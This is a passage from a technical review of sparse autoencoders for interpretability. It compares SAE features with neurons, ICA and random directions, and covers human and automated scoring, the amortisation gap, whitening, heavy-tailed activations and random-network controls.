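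In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. Independent components did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE features were barely ahead in the final layer. The coordinate axes were no more interpretable than random directions.

Scores for individual features vary widely around the average. Among the first five features in layer 1, whose order is arbitrary, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, meaning the description predicted the feature's activity worse than chance.

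Cunningham and colleagues checked in several ways whether the comparison was fair. The SAE features kept their lead when the scorer saw only random fragments, although all scores fell. The encoder's threshold, which silences weak activity and could make any direction look cleaner, did not explain the lead. Dictionaries with fewer vectors than the activations have dimensions also scored well, so the advantage doesn't require an overcomplete dictionary.

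They also compared each feature's score with the shape of its activity, which bears on the colour explanation. If many other features interfere with a measurement, their combined effect should look roughly Gaussian, so a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. This would also explain why independent components, which an algorithm selects for being non-Gaussian, were the best of the alternatives. But the correlation between kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, and score was small. It is 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table, so heavy tails account for about 2% to 6% of the variation in scores. This may understate their importance, because training has already selected sparse directions, leaving less variation in kurtosis to correlate with the scores.

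### When people do the judging

These scores come from language models. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested people, using two image-classification networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new images in the middle. They chose which of the new images belonged with the first nine. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other criteria.

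The researchers learned the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. Like an SAE, this method describes activations as sums of learned vectors, but it allows no negative numbers in the weights or the vectors. The researchers started from 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten vectors from the whole layer's activations to these images, and kept the vector that was most often the strongest. They then compared each neuron with the vector kept for it.

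| Experiment | Network | Dictionary vectors | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, original task | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II, contrast images matched for subject | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III, contrast images matched for subject | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The second experiment tried to correct a flaw in the first. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the contrasting ones all show dogs, a participant can answer correctly without noticing which pattern in the fish causes the activation. Colin and colleagues chose contrast images from the same or related categories to prevent this. They say this only partly worked, but the dictionary's advantage grew.

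People find dictionary vectors more coherent than neurons, by four to nine percentage points. Neurons were already well above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that single neurons are mostly unreadable. In both networks the dictionary vectors became easier to read in deeper layers, whereas the lead of Cunningham and colleagues' SAE shrank with depth. Images and text may differ in this respect, or GPT-4 may have missed patterns in the later layers of the language model, where features are often easiest to understand by their effect on the next word.

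The task tests only a narrow part of what a unit does. Participants saw images from the 150 that activated the unit most, out of tens of thousands, and did not have to describe the pattern.

### What a high score leaves out

A description such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on all harmful requests. The usual examples can't show whether it is, because they were chosen for activating the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asking for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

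In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features were fairly sensitive, meaning that they usually activated on new texts that imitated the ones they had activated on before. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24. Poor imitations don't seem to be the reason. Human judges, who didn't know which texts had activated the feature, rated 79% of those that hadn't as "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had.

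One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra, and training favours using one feature over two. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These figures are probably too high, since Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the sample in the largest SAEs.

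Hue scaling doesn't have this limitation because observers rate every colour around the circle, including those that contain no red. The results therefore show where red stops as well as where it is strongest.

Another test is whether readable features are more useful. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a feature's vector to its activations as it generates text, for example to make it talk about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability score and by how well they steered. They judged steering on whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that in any pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering about 65% of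 the time. When they used only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which were the best for steering, the correlation fell to about zero.

This is some evidence against the view that a readable feature is a concept the model uses, but it doesn't refute that view, because a feature could accurately indicate that a text is about cake and still have little influence on what the model writes next.

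### Judgements made before and after

The colour study could have failed, because the unique hues had been named before it was done. If the algorithm had returned orange and teal, researchers would not have said that it explained the unique hues. Earlier methods did fail in this way. The independent components of the Bristol pixels, for example, included no opponent colours. The four hues may not be elements of vision, but they gave the study a fixed target. The study also involved some hindsight, since Belsten and colleagues singled out the dictionary of six vectors partly because it matched. But choosing the number of vectors didn't let them choose the directions.

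An SAE feature is described only after it has been found. Testing the description on new text checks that it fits more than the original examples, and a feature can fail that test. But any regular pattern can pass, even if nobody had a concept for it beforehand. A high score therefore means that someone can describe the feature, but not necessarily that it matches an existing human category.

Tian and colleagues cite studies that first choose a list of concepts, then check whether a feature or group of features can detect each one. The comparison with colour is still uneven, because all six colour vectors had to match something. Each SAE that Wang and colleagues trained had about 16,000 features, and so about 16,000 chances to match any given concept. A fairer comparison would also count the features that match nothing.

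## Why opposite colours exclude each other, and why a one-pass encoder differs

When sparse coding describes a natural colour with six vectors, it never uses red and green together. Yet the two learned directions aren't exactly opposite, so some colours point partly towards both. If each unit only measured how far a colour points in its own direction, the red and green units would both respond to these colours. The exclusivity must therefore also depend on how the algorithm finds the weights, a step that SAEs replace with a single pass.

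### Competition between units

Belsten and colleagues found the weights with the Locally Competitive Algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues introduced in 2008. Each dictionary vector $d_i$ has a unit with an internal value $u_i$, and its weight $a_i$ is the amount by which that value exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\ u_i - \lambda).$$

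The constant $\tau$ sets the speed. When the values stop changing, the weights minimise the sparse coding objective with no weight below zero. (The squared error is halved here, which only rescales $\lambda$.)

Without the sum, each unit would settle at $d_i \cdot x$, the projection of the colour onto its vector, regardless of the other units. The sum makes the units interact through the inner products of their vectors. If two vectors point in similar directions, as those for green and yellow do, their inner product is positive and each unit inhibits the other when active. If the inner product is negative, as for red and blue, each unit excites the other when active.

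The penalty on total weight stops opposite colours, such as red and green, from being active together, even though their large negative inner products make them excite each other.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative angles, not the learned ones. Four vectors of length 1 lie in the colour plane: red at 0°, blue at 130°, green at 220° and yellow at 270°. The colour to encode also has length 1 and lies at 300°, between yellow and red.

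| Vector | Projection of the colour | Weight in the cheapest exact code | Range of hues with a positive weight | Range of hues with a positive projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0°) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 220° | 180° |
| Blue (130°) | −0.98 | 0 | 220° | 180° |
| Green (220°) | 0.17 | 0 | 140° | 180° |
| Yellow (270°) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 140° | 180° |

Projection followed by a threshold at zero activates red, green and yellow. Of the nonnegative codes that reproduce the colour exactly, the one with the smallest total weight, 1.37, uses only red and yellow. Red and green could also reproduce it, but they partly cancel, so their weights would have to be 1.53 and 1.35, a total of 2.88.

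With a threshold of 0.1, the Locally Competitive Algorithm settles at 0.40 for red and 0.77 for yellow. Green receives 0.17 from the colour itself and 0.31 from red, but yellow subtracts 0.49, which leaves green at about −0.01, below the threshold.

On the other side of red, excitation activates red even for colours that point away from it. A colour at 110° has a projection of −0.34 onto red, but its exact code is 1.23 of blue and 0.45 of red. Blue alone would overshoot the hue, and red corrects it. This is why exact inference keeps red active over 220° of hue, and why red and blue have broader ranges than green and yellow in the colour study.

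### How many pairs to expect

The same equations show which vectors can be active together. Let $r$ be the part of the colour the code leaves unexplained. Once the values have settled, every active vector satisfies $d_i \cdot r = \lambda$ and every inactive one satisfies $d_i \cdot r \le \lambda$. The active vectors therefore extend equally far in the direction of $r$, and no inactive vector extends further. If the tips of the dictionary vectors are the corners of a solid, the active vectors must be corners of the same face.

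In a plane, the solid is a polygon and its faces are edges, so only neighbouring directions can be active together. Red's neighbours are blue and yellow, so it can never share a code with green. The same is true of opposite directions in any set of four that surround the centre.

In three dimensions the faces are normally triangles, and a solid with $n$ corners and triangular faces has $3n - 6$ edges. Two corners with no edge between them are mutually exclusive. With four vectors as corners, there are six pairs and six edges, so no pair is exclusive. Five vectors give ten pairs and nine edges, so one pair is exclusive. Six give fifteen pairs and twelve edges, so three pairs are exclusive. Belsten and colleagues found exactly these numbers of exclusive pairs, but almost any dictionary that can represent every colour would give them.

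The number of exclusive pairs is therefore not evidence about natural colours, but the data do determine which colours exclude each other and whether the three pairs are separate. With six vectors, the only alternative to separate pairs is a chain, in which two of the vectors each have two opposites.

### What a single pass gets wrong

Belsten and colleagues compared sparse inference with projecting colours onto the same vectors and thresholding the results at zero. With projection, red and green were both active in one part of the colour plane, and blue and yellow were both active in another. In other large regions, only red or only blue was active, so many different colours produced the same response.

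In the worked example, each overlap is 40° wide, and so is each region with only red or only blue. Raising the threshold to 0.34 removes the overlaps for colours of length 1, but it widens the single-unit regions to 80°. For colours twice as saturated, the overlaps come back.

A threshold unit without a bias is active over exactly 180°, whichever way its weights point. In the exact code, red is active over 220° and green over 140°, so no choice of weights can reproduce it. Adding a bias doesn't solve this, because it moves the line between active and inactive colours but can't bend it, and the colours that use red fill a wedge wider than half the plane.

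SAEs have one advantage over the projection in the colour study, because the encoder's weights needn't match the dictionary vectors. If the encoder directions for red and green are 20° and 200°, the two units can never both be active, since one projection is always the negative of the other. The directions 110° and 290° do the same for blue and yellow. Each unit would then switch on or off 20° away from the correct hue. An SAE could learn to prevent opposite colours from being active together, but it would still get some of the codes wrong.

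### From three dimensions to thousands

The vectors in a colour dictionary are crowded together. In the example, the inner product of green and yellow is 0.64. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.02, so two unrelated features barely interfere with each other. But when a hundred such features are active at similar strength, the interference with any one of them typically adds up to about a fifth of its weight. The directions of related concepts, such as mathematics and algebra, may also overlap much more than random ones.

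The geometric reason for exclusivity is also weaker in high dimensions. Compressed sensing guarantees that, with a suitable dictionary, exact sparse inference recovers every combination of up to k features, for some k. If k is at least two, any two features can be active together. Pairs can still exclude each other in dictionaries that break the guarantee's conditions, for example by containing antipodal features. The opposition of red and green is therefore a poor guide to how most SAE features should behave.

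### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call a one-pass encoder "amortised" because the computation used to train it is spread over all the data it later processes. The amortisation gap is the difference between its codes and the best sparse codes. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

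O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder isn't flexible enough. Suppose that $N$ features share $M$ dimensions, with $M$ smaller than $N$ but large enough for compressed sensing to work, and that at least two features can be active together. The proof has four steps:

1. Give the encoder $N$ activations, each containing a different single feature, and write its values before the threshold in an $N$ by $N$ table. For the codes to be correct, each diagonal entry must equal the strength of its feature, and all the other entries must be zero or negative.
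2. Now combine two of the features. The encoder is linear before the threshold, so its values are the sum of two rows of the table.
3. The first unit must still give the strength of the first feature, so the second feature must add exactly zero to it. Repeating this for every pair makes all the entries off the diagonal zero.
4. Such a table has rank $N$, but a linear map from $M$ dimensions can't produce a rank above $M$, so no such encoder exists.

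The theorem shows that the encoder must get some codes wrong, but not how many or how badly. O'Neill and colleagues point out that this is compatible with earlier proofs that a similar encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes if it starts near the right dictionary.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result that allows a bias and any function in place of the threshold. In their model, each feature is either present or absent, and the data contain Gaussian noise. If a feature's vector is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other vector, no single projection gives the exact probability that the feature is present, because of "explaining away". For example, wet grass suggests that a sprinkler was on, but a wet roof suggests rain, which explains the grass and makes the sprinkler less likely.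 The roof is relevant to the sprinkler only because of how the grass looks, but a fixed projection gives the roof the same weight whether the grass is wet or dry. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest values, because whether one feature is active depends on all the others.

### How large the gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They matched each method's recovered features to the true ones, then scored the method by the average correlation between the true and recovered weights.

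A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder when both were trained directly on the true weights. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the true dictionary was supplied and only the weights had to be found, optimising the weights for each data point gave the best results.

In the realistic case, where the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the weights, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others on the weights. Its dictionary was also about 10% better than the SAE's. These runs used only 1,024 training points, which may have put the encoders at a disadvantage, since SAEs for language models train on millions or billions of activations. Sparse coding's advantage also shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models.

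One of the four methods kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with optimisation. In the realistic case, it did about as well as the SAE, which suggests that the dictionary was limiting its performance. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on new ones. For example, a test might combine features 1 and 3 when training had paired each only with feature 2. SAEs did badly, and optimising the weights on the same dictionary didn't solve the problem. With the true dictionary, the same optimisation recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried.

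So the encoder's errors matter less than the wrong directions in the dictionary. The two problems are related, though, because training adjusts the dictionary using the weights that the encoder produces. Vafaii and colleagues found evidence of this in their own sparse coding model, which has no encoder. When they removed the interactions between units, the model recovered fewer of the true directions, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more. Adding back only the inhibition restored much of the performance. With only the excitation, nearly the whole dictionary became active.

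### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a simpler way to let features compete. The algorithm picks the dictionary vector with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. In the worked example, it picks yellow first. The remainder then points exactly towards red, so the second step completes the optimal code.

Matching pursuit can still activate opposite colours together, because it never goes back to reduce an earlier activation. For a colour at 240°, the exact code with the smallest total activation is 0.65 of green and 0.45 of yellow. Matching pursuit starts with 0.94 of green, which is too much, then adds 0.26 of yellow and finally 0.22 of red to compensate. Competition between features therefore isn't enough to guarantee that red and green exclude each other.

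Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit. They first tested it on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. In a standard SAE, the children's vectors drifted towards their parents' vectors, a fault known as feature absorption. Their SAE recovered both the levels of the tree and the overlap between siblings when that overlap was low or moderate.

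They then trained it on the activations of four image models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many vectors as the activations had dimensions. It explained more of the variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active features. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but the ones it used for the same input overlapped less. An SAE that takes account of its earlier choices during inference can thus keep similar vectors in its dictionary without using them together.

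The results were worse on a language model. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained matching-pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 300 million tokens. They reconstructed the activations better than two standard types of SAE with the same average number of active features. But they did worse on sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few features can classify texts, and they had more feature absorption, which they had seemed to solve on artificial data. Training took around a day, compared with about two hours for a standard SAE. Chanin doesn't consider the analysis rigorous, but suspects that the more flexible encoder improved reconstruction without producing better features. Chanin saw something similar in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, where a few refinement steps helped on artificial data but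 more steps led to overfitting.

### Better inference and readable features

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether better inference makes features easier to describe. They trained a standard SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and the Locally Competitive Algorithm on GPT-2 Small activations from 406 million tokens. Each dictionary had 16,896 vectors. GPT-4o described 500 random features from each and scored the descriptions with a detection test.

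The median F1 score was around 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the Locally Competitive Algorithm, and 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer. Competition between units, which keeps red and green apart, did not make the features more readable. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning. Their version of the competitive algorithm reconstructed the activations less accurately than the SAE, but it also used only about half as many active features. They have no explanation for the hidden layer's higher score. The standard SAE's features were fairly readable without exact inference, so the colour explanation can't rely on exact inference to account for them.

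Other tests measure how useful the features are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that optimising the weights for each activation gave better probing results than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets they tested with Gemma 2 2B. Vafaii and colleagues compared their model with SAEs on the same language model, using dictionaries of about 524,000 features. A single feature from their model classified texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. The difference was larger when they used features to change one attribute that the language model represents without changing others. Their model scored 0.827 on this test, compared with 0.748 for the SAE.

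Vafaii and colleagues also changed how the dictionary learns, so they can't credit these gains to inference alone. A model that combined iterative inference with a standard learning method scored 75.1% and 0.685, worse than the one-pass SAEs.

The attribute test also bears on Bricken and colleagues' worry that iterative inference might find features the network can't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider it too restrictive to rule out stronger encoders for this reason, because the activations result from many rounds of computation. If the network couldn't use the features from iterative inference, changing them should have had less effect on its output. In the experiment by Vafaii and colleagues, changing these features altered the intended attribute more often than changing SAE features did, and disturbed other attributes less.

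## How activations are distributed

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so researchers cannot plot their distribution directly. Instead, they choose a direction, project many activations onto it and look at the resulting one-dimensional distribution. The colour explanation can hold only if these distributions have much heavier tails along some directions than along others.

### Measuring the tails

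In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million activations from random positions in a standard set of texts. They then ran independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens the data and rotates the axes until the distribution along each one is as far from Gaussian as possible.

Before whitening, Liu and Han divided each activation by its length, because a few extremely long activations often stopped the algorithm from converging. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the number of layers that met the strict convergence standard from 2 to 8 out of 12. For difficult layers, they accepted a result if 95% of the components had stabilised, or else searched for fewer components.

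Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along 32,768 random directions per layer, along the dictionary vectors of published SAEs, and along the independent components. In all three models, activations were close to Gaussian along the random directions, had heavier tails along the SAE vectors, and had the heaviest tails along the independent components. Liu and Han also list the kurtosis of 150 randomly chosen components, 50 from each model. The median is about 20, not far below the 27 that Belsten and colleagues found for natural colours along L−M.

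### Why random directions look Gaussian

In thousands of dimensions, activations along random directions would look Gaussian whether or not most of the activation space had structure. A random direction overlaps slightly with a very large number of components, and the sum of many small independent contributions is nearly Gaussian.

Suppose that whitened data consist of $d$ independent components, each with excess kurtosis $\kappa$. Along a direction of length 1 whose coordinates on these components are $v_i$, the excess kurtosis is $\kappa \sum_i v_i^4$. Its average over all directions is

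$$\frac{3\kappa}{d+2}.$$

With three components and $\kappa = 20$, the average is 12, so most directions would show the heavy tails. With 2,304 components it is 0.03, so the data would look Gaussian in almost every direction, even though every component has heavy tails. Even a direction fairly close to a component, 60° away, keeps only a sixteenth of that component's excess kurtosis.

Finding heavy-tailed directions in activations therefore requires a search, and a search through so many dimensions can find heavy tails in pure noise. In a sample of a million whitened Gaussian points in 2,304 dimensions, each point lies about 48 standard deviations from the centre. Along the direction towards any one of them, that point alone raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 5. A single point makes no noticeable difference in the colour study, which had 226 million points in three dimensions.

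Of the 150 independent components sampled, 133 have an excess kurtosis above 5.3, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The ICA objective that Liu and Han used also gives extreme values less weight than kurtosis does. But ICA finds at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it can't rule out other heavy-tailed directions.

### What SAEs find

Activations have heavier tails along SAE vectors than along random directions, as the colour explanation predicts. They have even heavier tails along the independent components, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and an SAE also has to reconstruct the activations. Even in the colour study, two of the six vectors (black and white) lie along an axis where the data have lighter tails than a Gaussian.

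The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. For ICA, Liu and Han measured kurtosis along the directions that compute a component's value from an activation, but for SAEs they used the dictionary vectors, which turn feature values back into an activation. A projection onto a dictionary vector includes interference from other active features, which makes the distribution look more Gaussian. Measuring kurtosis along the encoder's directions would be fairer.

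The two methods find partly the same directions. In the samples of 50 components, the median component had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44 with its closest SAE vector, depending on the model. The best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, while the worst were around 0.1, no better than matches from a large dictionary of random vectors. One component in GPT-2 Small responded to the word "after", and its closest SAE feature was the most active feature on the same token, although their similarity was only 0.44. So SAE training seems to favour heavy-tailed directions, but the tails alone don't determine the dictionary.

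### Are heavy-tailed directions readable?

For each of the 150 components in the sample, experts read the text that activated it most and tested their ideas on new sentences. They found a label for 142 components and were highly confident in 127 of these. A second expert then tested the 127 labels with pairs of similar sentences, one that should activate the component and one that shouldn't. This expert judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" responded strongly to tactical advice about fighting a dragon, but hardly at all to a sentence of the same form about dinner.

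The published values suggest a strong link between heavy tails and readability. The experts were highly confident about only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis below 2, but about 126 of the other 140. Cunningham and colleagues found only a weak link, but they looked at SAE features, which training had already made sparse. ICA has to return a full set of axes, so some can be nearly Gaussian.

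The software displayed each component's kurtosis while the experts were labelling it, which could have influenced their judgement. Liu and Han also did not have anyone label random directions or SAE features by the same procedure, so the 142 labels have no baseline.

A heavier tail also doesn't mean that a component represents a more abstract concept. The component for "after" had the highest excess kurtosis in the sample, 298, while components for cryptography and immigration policy had about 5 and 6. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text was required for a component to respond as it does in the full text. Components that required more text tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The colour explanation may therefore work better for features that detect single words than for features that represent the broader concepts that interest researchers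 most.

The components were useful as well as readable. In sparse probing, ICA did about as well as published SAEs and better than principal components analysis, which uses only variance and not the shape of the distribution.

Liu and Han also removed the components most associated with one topic and checked how this affected classifiers for that topic and for others. When they removed a small or moderate number of components, ICA affected the classifier for the chosen topic more selectively than SAEs did. When they removed more, SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. They warn against relying on this test alone because its results can depend heavily on the settings.

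### Whitening

Belsten and colleagues whitened the colours before learning a dictionary, and Liu and Han whitened activations as part of ICA. Researchers usually train SAEs without whitening, so the squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, whatever the shape of the distribution's tails in those directions.

In language models, the imbalance can be extreme. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Similarly, a colour dictionary trained without whitening could fail to capture the difference between red and green.

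Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whether whitening helps. They trained 40 ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using each of 20 combinations of settings once with whitening and once without.

| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
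| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Changing one class without the others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and reduced explained variance by about 5%. The scores in the second and third rows measure disentanglement, which is whether researchers can change one attribute without disturbing others. One test removes features related to gender from a classifier that should depend only on profession. Whitening raised these two scores by 54% and 372% for ReLU SAEs, but had no significant effect on them for TopK SAEs.

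The 372% looks less impressive given that, even with whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored worse on both disentanglement tests than the TopK SAEs did without it. Whitening may mostly have corrected a weakness of the ReLU SAEs. None of the tests involved a person or a language model describing a feature, so they don't show whether whitening makes features easier to interpret.

Sarawatula and Klindt also ran a simulation that shows why whitening could matter. They mixed two sparse sources in two dimensions and tried about a million pairs of directions. The pairs that gave the sparsest weights matched the original sources well only after whitening.

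However, their SAE method differs from the one in the colour study. They applied the sparsity penalty to the whitened activations but reversed the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions still dominated the error. In the colour study, every direction counted equally in both the penalty and the error.

Delisle and Tan separately tested whitening on four models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, but more than doubled the total error. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, it changed the error outside that direction by less than 2%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction reduced the error on Qwen by 38%, so nearly all the benefit of whitening on that model seems to have come from dealing with one direction.

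Removing that direction also changed how accurately language models described the 100 features that most affected each tested model's predictions. The descriptions became more accurate for six of the eight models, though only slightly for one of them, and less accurate for the other two. Sparse probing accuracy with 20 features changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

Some published SAEs avoid part of the problem in other ways. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length, and Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without extremely long activations.

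Whitening also carries a risk, because it gives noise in low-variance directions as much weight as anything else. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest this as a reason for their lower explained variance. In *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado showed a related problem. When ICA maximises kurtosis on natural images, it builds its filters from the principal components with the least variance, so all the filters respond to fine detail. In the colour data, L−M also had the least variance and the heaviest tails, but people can see differences along that direction.

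### Heavy tails without concepts

Differences in length between activations can produce heavy tails without any special directions. If activations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, except that one activation in a hundred is ten times as long, the excess kurtosis is more than 70 along every direction and gives no reason to choose one direction over another.

Vision researchers raised this objection to sparse coding in the 1990s. Some parts of a natural image are nearly uniform and others have strong contrast, so a filter that ignores average brightness gives many outputs near zero and a few large ones, even if it doesn't match any meaningful pattern. Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998) also note that many projections of natural images have long tails. A long-tailed output is therefore weak evidence that a filter has found interesting structure.

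The objection is less of a problem for Liu and Han, who gave all activations the same length and found that random directions were nearly Gaussian. It also can't fully explain the colour result, because variation in length alone would make the tails equally heavy in every whitened direction. But it applies to SAEs trained on activations whose lengths vary.

A unit can also have high excess kurtosis because it is rarely active. If it is on for a small fraction $p$ of tokens and off for the rest, its excess kurtosis is roughly $1/p$, whether it responds to a concept, an unusual symbol or a position in the text.

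Position accounts for some of the most extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the largest share of variance in any one direction fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed above 99%, so the first position can't be the only cause in that model.

Heavy tails can also come from the way a model was trained. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out that the individual coordinates of a transformer's activations should have no special significance in theory, but do in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each parameter. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. The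 special coordinates didn't appear when the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't scale updates this way.

Other research supports this explanation. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), adjusting a setting to make Adam less adaptive reduced the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which rotating the coordinates used for training removed the outliers without harming performance. Architecture matters too, since a redesigned model in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) had kurtosis orders of magnitude lower than that of a standard Llama model.

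The kurtosis figures in research on outliers aren't always comparable with those for independent components. *From Attention to Activation* (2024), for example, uses kurtosis to measure how unequal the coordinates of a single activation are. A coordinate that is equally large for every token would give each activation a high kurtosis, but the coordinate's own distribution across tokens would have no tail.

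*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier coordinates in BERT to how often tokens occur, and removing one or two of these coordinates made the model less accurate. The heavy tails may therefore come from both the statistics of text and the training algorithm. To test how much the readable features depend on outliers, one could train a language model twice, once with Adam and once with an algorithm that produces no outliers, and fit SAEs to both versions.

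## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

To find out how much of an SAE's readability comes from learning, researchers can replace the learned values in either the network or the SAE with random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that these controls challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. If features stay readable when the network's weights are random, the statistics of the input may be enough to produce them, since most words are rare and text therefore has heavy-tailed structure before any network processes it. Randomising the SAE's own vectors instead tests whether readability depends on the directions found in training. If the features are still readable, a high score is poor evidence that those directions are right.

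### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs for five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with Gaussian noise in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
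- the same, except that it keeps the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that uses the trained weights but replaces the embedding with fresh noise every time a token occurs

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and kept 32 features active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test.

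In many settings, the randomised networks scored about as well as the trained one, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained network led more clearly in the smallest models than in the largest. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues used a billion tokens for two of the models and when they varied the size and sparsity of the SAEs for another model.

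The scores did depend somewhat on how much data the SAE was trained on. With only a million tokens, an SAE for the trained one-billion-parameter model scored much lower in the later layers.

The noise control shows little more than that the scorer doesn't accept every description. With a new vector at every occurrence of a token, a feature's activity has almost no connection to the text, so no description of the text could predict it. The networks with random but fixed embeddings are more informative. They haven't learned which words are similar or how sentences work, but the same token always gets the same vector, and that alone was often enough for a high score.

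### One token or many

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to give simpler features, so they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. They took the texts that activated a feature most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

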